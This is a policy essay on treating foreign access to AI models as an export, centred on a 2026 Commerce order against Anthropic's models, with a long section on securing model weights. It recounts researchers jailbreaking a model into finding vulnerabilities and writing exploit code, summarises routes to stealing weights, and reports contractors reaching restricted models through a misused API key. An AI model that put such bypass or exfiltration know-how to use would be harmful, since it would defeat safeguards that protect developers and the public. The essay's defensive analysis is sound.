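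The user's purpose is a better way to distinguish these cases. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extracting capabilities at scale, through unauthorised access, to develop models for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. This definition excludes a software company that sends millions of prompts to check its own code and a business that distils a model with the developer's permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already make a similar distinction by restricting the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

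A developer has to know how a transfer rule applies before the data leaves, but a customer's purpose usually becomes clear only afterwards. According to Anthropic, a single prompt from one of the campaigns could look harmless, and only the repetition across accounts revealed its purpose. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the answers were already in China by then.

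Purpose therefore works better as a reason to punish someone than as a test of whether a duty applies. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April 2026, takes this approach. It would have the government identify and publicly list the companies responsible for extraction campaigns and consider sanctions, without treating every foreign API account as an export.

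A legislature could base the rule on what an API returns, since developers know that in advance. Many American companies already hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, and Lambert thinks that answers without it are much harder to train on. The rule could treat an API that reveals full reasoning or detailed internal scores as closer to weight access, and exempt ordinary answers. This distinction would be imperfect, because users have sometimes gotten models to output reasoning that the developer meant to hide.

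Volume could still play a smaller role, as a reason to question a customer. The three agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. Such a customer might have to prove its identity and explain how it plans to use the answers. The firm in Chile could keep asking about its pump without these checks.

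## The June 2026 order on foreign access to Claude models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department treated foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models as an export that needed a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. No other government has tried a rule like this on a working model.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend their own systems. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped to test Fable and approved its release.

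Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government heard about the findings, and the two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the government had given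 the company only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic disabled both models that night but kept its older ones running.

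### Two more letters

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June, allowing some access to Mythos but none to Fable. He wrote that there were now enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos access to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

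Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners.

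### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

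Is-informed letters usually have much narrower targets. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used them to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for fearing foreign spies, but says that using the military-intelligence provision this broadly has no precedent. The department could fairly answer that a Chinese agency can evade narrower limits by opening an account through a front company in any country, but that argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything.

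The emerging-technology provision has a procedural problem. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the same section of the statute requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that licences do. That may be right about the military-intelligence provision, but it doesn't explain why the department could skip the process for emerging technologies.

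Mayer Brown questions whether a model is controlled "technology" at all, because Lutnick did not identify any item whose development, production or use requires the models.

### Was access an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. A control on weights would have the firmest legal basis, but it would not apply to customers.

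A control on outputs fits the government's stated worry better, because an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled information. But according to Harvard Law Review, the letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so that a total ban was the only reliable precaution. The legal question then depends on how serious Amazon's discovery was, which the two sides disputed.

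The remaining possibility is that any foreign use of the model is an export. The best evidence that Lutnick took this view is his second letter, which allowed trusted partners to "access" Mythos by waiving the licence needed to "export" it to them. The argument for this view is largely the same as the argument for calling API use a transfer. Foreign users can do much of what they could do with the weights, and they may be able to train an imitation of the model on its answers.

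*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains why controlling remote access appeals to officials. The weights of most American frontier models stay in the United States while people around the world use the models, so a control that covers only moving the technology misses most of what worries the government.

That argument shows why a government might want to control access, but it doesn't show that the existing regulations do. BIS had advised three times that using software in the cloud is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The emerging-technology provision doesn't obviously provide it either, since a power to control exports of a technology doesn't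 settle what counts as exporting it.

Harvard Law Review suggests another defence, which is that the regulations exclude software a company has already distributed widely. This might have applied to Fable, which Anthropic offered to the general public, but not to Mythos. The defence is awkward even for Fable, because Anthropic had given the public access to the software without distributing the software itself.

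The case against the order seems clearly stronger under the law as it stood in June. The sentence Bloomberg quoted doesn't mention prompts or answers, so Anthropic could have argued that it forbade only sending or showing the models themselves to foreigners. With criminal penalties at stake, Anthropic did not test that reading.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during the shutdown.

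Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 export-control statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which the president cannot restrict under his emergency economic powers. This last argument is much less promising than the claim that access is not an export, because the protection for informational materials is in the emergency-powers statute and Lutnick relied on the export-control statute.

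Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcing it in the meantime. Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, leaving nothing for an injunction to stop. A court could dismiss the case as moot, meaning that no live dispute remains. Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the power to bring the restrictions back, and American courts sometimes hear a case for that reason. There is no published ruling on the merits, so the case has not settled whether API access is an export.

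### Customers and allies

The shutdown hurt some of the people trying to make the models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the Claude models while evaluating them. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

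Several European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* links the order to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British consortium's plan for a domestic frontier model. Projects of that size take a long time to prepare, so the order probably helped their supporters argue for them but did not cause them. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI says they did not discuss the order.

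Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, claim that competitors responded to the order almost immediately. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model the next day, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day later. Japan's Sakana advertised its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Sakana's slogan is good evidence that companies saw a selling point in the order. The release dates are much weaker evidence of a response, because large models take longer than a day or two to train.

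Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growing use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The Chinese share rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, and the Chinese models are cheap, so the figures cannot show how many customers left American companies because of the order. There is good evidence of anger and worry, but very little yet of customers switching.

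### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and few online services could have done better. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. A payment card identifies whoever pays, who may be an employer with thousands of staff. Many API customers also build the model into their own products, so Anthropic may not know who the end user is.

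Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, but the wording Bloomberg quoted differed in two ways. The legal term "foreign person" excludes permanent residents, so the order did not cover a French citizen with a green card. A licence requirement for "any destination worldwide" would also cover an American using Fable in Paris, if access counts as an export. Anthropic could have blocked most users abroad by location, but to block foreign persons inside the United States, it would have had to know each user's immigration status.

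The EU's remote-access rule depends on which organisation has access and where that organisation is. A seller can usually find out both from a contract. The table compares the order with an American version of the EU rule, assuming API access counts under both.

| User of the model | Licence needed under the June order? | Transfer under an American version of the EU rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A French company in Paris | Yes | Yes |
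| A French citizen on a work visa, employed by an American company in Seattle | Yes | No |
| A French citizen with a green card, in the same job | No | No |
| An American employee of the same company, working from Paris | Yes, on the wording quoted | No |
| One of Legion's developers in Canada | Yes | No, if Legion employs them directly |

The second letter moved towards the EU approach. Lutnick approved a list of organisations and allowed their foreign employees access too, so Anthropic did not have to check anyone's nationality. This is practical for a hundred known companies, but no official could draw up such a list for the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's account, had access to Fable.

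Lutnick used "export" for both using a model and receiving it, and the licence exemption, as reported, didn't distinguish between them either. Read literally, it also let Anthropic send the weights of Mythos to any organisation on the list. Nobody seems to have intended this, and Anthropic had no reason to do it, but a law that uses one word for both API access and weight access will tend to forbid too much or permit too much.

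Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need similar checks. Such checks might make a future order less disruptive, but people would have to show identity documents to use a chatbot, and AI companies would hold a great many copies of those documents.

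### Foreign-born researchers

For two weeks Anthropic needed a licence to let its foreign employees use either model, although some of them had presumably helped build both. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that foreign-born people make up as much as 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American AI companies, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would bar most of these companies' engineers from their own best models.

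That conclusion is too strong, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them. The figure doesn't show how many are on temporary visas, but even a much smaller share could include people a company cannot easily replace. Anthropic trained a new safety filter before the order ended, so the ban may have slowed the repair work but didn't stop it.

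Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees in his first revision of the order, which suggests that the department also found this part hard to defend. The EU rule exempts a company's own employees from the start. That exemption works well when employees can only send prompts to a model, but not when they can copy the weights.

### A private order

Anthropic learned of the order when it took effect. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but gave no details of the evidence. The government didn't publish the letter, and the public read it only because journalists obtained copies.

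The House members asked whether other companies' models had the same ability, whether the department had tested all the models by the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade it to lift the order. Kessler later said that the department had evaluated the risk of spreading the model and that the analysis was the job of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

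Secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that in August a federal judge held that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. That ruling concerned a different department and a different measure, so it does not show why Lutnick acted. But publishing his reasons and applying one standard to every company would have left much less room for suspicion.

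A government can act quickly and still give reasons, and it can promise a review within days. The government could fairly say that it had no time for a long procedure, since Ireland's inquiry into TikTok took years and a serious flaw in a hacking model must be dealt with sooner. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds for all developers. The next company would then at least know what might lead to an order.

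### Did the order reduce the risk?

While Fable was off, no one could use it, including foreign spies. The order did not restrict other companies' models. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that they found the same vulnerabilities as Fable had. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

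Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the tests are right, a foreign agency could have done everything in Amazon's report with a model that remained on sale. The best argument for taking Amazon's method seriously is that it might still have been a first step towards something worse.

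The lasting improvement came from the new safety filter, not from checking users' nationality. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic could have added the filter without a worldwide shutdown, but if Sacks is right that the company had refused to act, the order may have pressured it into doing so.

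Nationality is a poor guide to this danger. A Chinese intelligence officer with an account would already be breaking Anthropic's rules, probably under a false name, and a question about citizenship would hardly deter them. A Canadian software developer would answer it honestly and lose access, while an American criminal would keep it.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) concludes that the government's changes of course were not a win for security. That seems right about the shutdown but perhaps a little harsh on the agreement that ended it. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them quickly about serious attempts to bypass its safeguards, and neither promise requires anyone to treat a prompt as an export.

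### What the Commerce Department has done since

The department has not renounced its theory. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the president's June executive order. That order set up a voluntary system in which developers let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The threat may make another letter unnecessary. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, on the same day Lutnick partly reversed the Anthropic order.

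Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards across the government, according to Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026). The department's next rule on remote access, in November 2026, did not provide those standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) shows that the rule concerns computing power, not models.

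The November rule also uses a different legal method. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule controls the shipment of chips, and remote use matters only as a reason to require a licence. BIS therefore did not have to claim that a customer who rents a chip over a network has received an export.

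No other order like the one to Anthropic has become public. But is-informed letters are confidential, so a company that received one and complied might never mention it.

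## Whether transfer safeguards would protect model weights

If remote access to weights counted as a transfer, a developer would have to assess the destination's law and add safeguards before giving a foreign host or contractor access. Europe's safeguards for personal data are designed mainly to keep foreign authorities from demanding the data. Weights also need protection from thieves, some of whom may work for a government but don't rely on its legal powers.

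### Who might steal weights

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts on security and AI and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It set a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5, and suggested the measures a developer would need to reach each level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who opens the weights |
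| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that let staff use the weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network for weights that are not serving customers |

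RAND listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. One requires only a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Others involve bribery, extortion or an armed break-in. Blocking one method gains a developer little if another still works, so even excellent software security leaves the weights exposed if a second copy is badly guarded.

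The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has since been building prototypes for a standard that companies could adopt.

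### What developers and the EU require

Anthropic, a leading developer, introduced its current standard, ASL-3, with the model Claude Opus 4, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten measures that protect weights under this standard, including limits on outgoing data, a requirement that a second employee approve access, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations attempted from outside approved network locations.

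Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop most criminals and corporate spies. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. The standard would therefore not cover an administrator who planned to steal the weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do this alone. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's later report, Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable state attackers, and expects the problem to get harder as developers rent computing power from more providers,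 some with weaker security than others.

In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic said it had built prototypes of isolated environments and planned to run some models in them soon. Most of that work tested how much the isolation would slow staff down, not physical security. Anthropic also set new goals for guarding data centres because it is building more of its own.

Other developers' security levels are harder to determine. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few had started on SL4, but acknowledged that companies do not publish this information.

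The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and developers may show compliance by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

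Developers that follow the Code must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" to prevent the unauthorised release, access or theft of their models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The duty lasts for the model's whole life and covers physical security and insiders. "Adequate" is vague, although signatories accept in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) that they will often need at least the state of the art. As ASIS describes it, the duty doesn't depend on anything crossing a border, so it would also apply to the employees whom the remote-access rule leaves out.

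### Matching the safeguards

Most of the safeguards for personal data have a rough counterpart in weight security.

| Safeguard for personal data | Closest measure for weights | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, with the keys at home | The same | Theft of a stored copy | Theft while the model is running |
| Split processing | Dividing the model between sites | Theft of the whole model from one site | Theft of a useful part |
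| Access controls | Two-person approval and copy-resistant interfaces | Use of a stolen password, or one dishonest employee | Insiders who work together, or a flaw in the interface |
| Contract clauses | Security terms and a right to inspect the host | Carelessness by the host | Outside thieves and governments |
| Staff policies | Vetting, training and monitoring | Some insiders | Insiders who give no warning signs |

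Key custody is the transfer safeguard that best suits model weights, since encrypting a backup and keeping the keys in the home country protects weights as well as it protects personal data. RAND recommends that developers do this at Security Level 2 (SL2), with 256-bit encryption and a separate key management system.

Split processing works less well for weights than for personal data. Developers already spread large models over many processors, but they normally keep the processors close together because these exchange numbers for every token. If half the model ran in Ireland and half in Singapore, and a message took a fifth of a second to go there and back, a user would get at most five tokens a second, assuming each token needed one round trip. Part of a model might also be dangerous on its own. Many models consist partly of "experts", groups of weights that handle different inputs, and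 RAND warns that a thief with a quarter of such a model might already have dangerous capabilities.

Contracts are most useful against companies that have a lot to lose. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them, and worried that a host might steal a competitor's model. Max Hodak replied, in a discussion that Habryka reproduced, that this would be a felony and would permanently damage the host. Habryka also thought such a theft unlikely, but noted that companies have committed serious fraud with less to gain. A contract adds little to criminal law here, except that a right to inspect the host might help the developer detect a theft.

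Staff policies under the GDPR mostly tell employees what to do if an official demands data, but a developer protecting weights has to consider that an employee may steal them. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Training staff to report concerns is therefore worthwhile, but in the other cases nobody is known to have noticed anything.

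Pseudonymisation has no real counterpart for model weights, because they have no separate label that could be removed to make them less dangerous. The nearest equivalent is to send a weaker model abroad.

### Weights have to be readable to run

Ordinary encryption cannot protect weights while a model is running, because the processor needs their actual values. Cryptographers can calculate with encrypted numbers, but these methods add an enormous amount of computation to a process that already requires a lot.

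Because of the same difficulty, the EDPB could not identify an effective technical measure for cloud services and support. Model weights differ because nobody has to read them to serve customers, whereas a support engineer has to read a customer's record to correct it. Only the chips running the model need the weights unencrypted, so a developer could in principle prevent everyone at the foreign site from reading them.

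Confidential computing is a way of doing this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. It could work as follows:

1. The processor creates a key inside the sealed area and never releases it.
2. The developer checks digitally signed evidence that the processor is genuine and is running an approved program.
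3. The developer sends the weights in a form that only that key can decrypt.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, runs the model and sends out only the answers.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in 2024. RAND said the developer must audit and sign in advance the program that uses the weights, and that the program must be unable to output the weights or their decryption key. The hardware must also resist physical attack, which confidential computing on AI chips did not do at the time.

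Resistance to physical tampering matters most when the chips are abroad. A remote hacker has to attack the program from outside, but the host has the chips in its building and may be able to attach equipment to them. If the local government takes over the building, it can study the chips for as long as it likes.

Confidential computing would not stop a dishonest employee of the developer from approving a program that leaked the weights, or a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers. The host could still switch the machines off. For SL5, RAND proposed a tamperproof device that would hold the weights permanently and do nothing except run and fine-tune the model, but RAND knew of no such device.

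If the hardware worked as intended, a copy of the weights in a foreign data centre could be safer than a copy at the developer's headquarters that engineers can open. Under the borrowed rule, only the foreign copy would require safeguards.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the place where it keeps the weights. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day:

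1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days

Without the limit, the theft could take only a couple of hours. The delay gives the developer time to notice, and after 100 days the developer may have a better model anyway.

However, RAND warns that a thief may not need the whole file. A copy that keeps only four bits of each weight can still perform decently, and part of the model may be enough. RAND therefore recommends assuming that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full file. The thief would then need 100 gigabytes, which would take 10 days to transfer.

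RAND's example limit for SL4 is much stricter, at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year across all connections. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day, so stealing 100 gigabytes would take two years.

The difficulty is that answers to customers count towards the limit too. If each customer receives 2,000 tokens a day at four bytes each, that is 8 kilobytes per customer:

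10 GB per day ÷ 8 KB = 1.25 million customers

137 MB per day ÷ 8 KB = about 17,000 customers

The stricter limit would suit a research cluster, but a popular service would reach it very quickly. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. RAND wanted more research before anyone chose a figure.

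A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, since one that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. RAND's higher security levels therefore ban personal devices near the machines and require guards at every entrance.

### Studying the law to prevent a theft

A transfer impact assessment mainly covers lawful demands from authorities in the destination country, but very few of the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND lists require legal power. A foreign agency can attack a server in Ireland from its own country, and a criminal can bribe an engineer at the developer's headquarters, where nobody would have assessed a transfer.

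A developer that relied on this kind of assessment might approve a badly guarded data centre because the country has excellent privacy law, or reject a country with a harsh surveillance statute even if the hardware there would keep everyone out.

A host that has never noticed a theft may have missed one, so a clean record is poor evidence of security. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of, and even those that come to light have often gone on for years.

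The country where the weights are held still matters. RAND says its analysis understates how hard protecting weights is for developers based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home, and the same should apply to a copy held there. Officials in such a country could seize a machine or threaten a technician. To judge that risk, a developer needs to know what the agencies do in practice. Knowing whether the surveillance law is proportionate or gives people a right of appeal would help little.

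A security measure can therefore fail as a transfer safeguard, as TikTok's encryption did, and still be what a developer needs against a thief who has neither a password nor a legal order.

### A weight-access assessment

A better assessment would keep the useful parts of the European procedure and replace most of the legal research with security questions. It could have six steps:

1. **Map the access.** List every copy of the weights and everyone who can copy, run or alter one, including the developer's own employees.
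2. **Name the importer.** Record who owns it, who can give its staff orders and which subcontractors it uses.
3. **Find the fastest way out.** Estimate how long each person or company would need to take a useful part of the model, over the network or by hand.
4. **Test the defences.** Decide which of RAND's attackers they should stop, and pay an outside team to try to get past them.
5. **Consider the local authorities.** Judge whether they could take the machines or put pressure on staff, whatever the law says.
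6. **State the residual risk.** Write down who could still succeed, have a named executive accept or refuse that risk, and set a date for review.

There is some precedent for transfer safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in Habryka's discussion, required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

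Suppose the Irish developer wants to run a one-terabyte model for 300,000 customers in a foreign country that has an adequacy decision. If it were sending personal data, it could skip the assessment of the country's law. For the weights, it starts with the map. It finds that 40 of the host's technicians can enter the hall, which other companies also use, and that a repair firm in a third country can log in to the system that starts and stops the machines. Six of the developer's own engineers have administrator rights from Dublin.

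The developer next looks for the fastest way someone could get the weights out. Its customers receive about 2.4 gigabytes of answers a day, so it limits outgoing data to 3 gigabytes a day. A thief trying not to disrupt the service could use only the remaining 0.6 gigabytes, and would need about 167 days to take 100 gigabytes. Physical theft is the greater worry. A technician who removed a disk would get an encrypted file, but one who attached equipment to a running machine might get readable weights.

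The developer closes the repair firm's account and moves its machines to a separate locked room, which RAND treats as a minimum for cloud hosting at SL4. It also turns on confidential computing and requires two people to approve any change to the program that runs the model. An outside team then tries for a month to steal a fake copy of the weights and fails.

The developer concludes that the site's security should stop criminals and a single dishonest technician, but not the local government if its officials occupied the room for a week, or a major intelligence agency that made the theft a priority. The responsible executive decides to host a weaker model there and serve the strongest one from Ireland, which means a slight delay for those customers. This removes the risks to the strongest model from the host and the local government. The intelligence agency could still attack the servers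 in Ireland, so the developer has to repeat the assessment there.

### The case for a weak duty

The duty to map access would probably be worth having even if a legislature adopted nothing else, because developers can't protect copies they don't know about. RAND notes that researchers may copy weights to another server for their own work, and it treats keeping all copies in a few monitored places as a precondition for many other controls.

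Habryka's dispute with Anthropic shows how unclear it can be how many people have access to model weights. Habryka had assumed that "sophisticated insiders" meant 50 to 100 people at Anthropic, and estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if the term included everyone at the cloud companies who could reach the machines. An Anthropic employee replied that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that the company's partners had thousands of them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, said its protections covered all its cloud environments. Both replies could be true, but an outsider cannot check without a list of who has access. Three months later, Anthropic's February 2026 report still defined these insiders by their access to the systems, not to the weights.

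Access can also go unnoticed inside the company. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained an API key and were using models they weren't supposed to reach, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks, although Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors got no weights. A map might not have revealed the flaw they used, but it would have shown which suppliers' systems to check.

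Anthropic (2026) proposes in its policy framework that the unauthorised removal of weights should count as a critical safety incident. A developer with a record of where every copy is and who can access it would also have a much better chance of noticing such an incident and finding the cause.

The duty would add fairly little work, since a well-run developer needs this information anyway and could produce much of it automatically from its access system. A regulator could also enforce the duty. As with the gaps in TikTok's assessments, it could penalise a developer for leaving a host off its map without having to prove that anyone had stolen the weights.

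Companies might treat the map as paperwork and just change the date on last year's version. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing a few accounts and checking whether they appear on the map.

A more serious problem is that a complete list of who can reach a model's weights would greatly help a thief. Anthropic already withholds its caveats about six of its ten security measures from the public version of its August report. A developer could keep the full list on its own isolated system, send the regulator only the number of people with each kind of access in each country, and let inspectors read the rest on site.

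## Other legal tests for access from abroad

A legislature could make developers map and secure access to their weights without adopting the EDPB's definition of a transfer, but it would still have to say which kinds of foreign access trigger those duties. It could apply them only when a copy leaves the country, or it could base them on what someone abroad can do with the weights. American lawmakers and agencies have tried other triggers, including foreign use of an item, the country where a customer has its headquarters, and a list of risky countries.

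### Has a usable copy left?

Under a copying test, a developer makes a transfer only when a copy of the weights reaches another country and someone there could use it. Creating a login is not a transfer, and neither is running the model on a domestic server for a customer abroad. An encrypted backup stored abroad doesn't count either, as long as the keys stay at home.

BIS's advisory opinions on hosted software took nearly the same approach. They added the condition that users abroad receive no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. Category 4E091, the short-lived control on model weights, also depended on where the weights were.

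The test is fairly clear, because engineers and lawyers can usually agree on whether a file has crossed a border. But "usable" needs a careful definition. A compressed or partial copy may be good enough for a thief, so a law that counted only complete copies would be easy to avoid. Someone could also send half the weights to one country and half to another, so the law would have to count both halves as one copy.

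Critics usually say the test applies too late. This is true when a developer grants access carelessly, because giving someone an administrator's password triggers no duties until that person copies the file, and none at all if they only run the model where it is. The criticism is unfair when a developer plans to send weights abroad, because the developer would need its licence or safeguards first.

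### Who controls the weights?

A control test depends on what a person abroad can do in practice. One version would say that a developer makes a transfer when it gives someone abroad the ability to do any of these things:

1. Take a usable copy of the weights.
2. Alter the weights that the developer uses to serve other people.
3. Run the model without the developer's safeguards.

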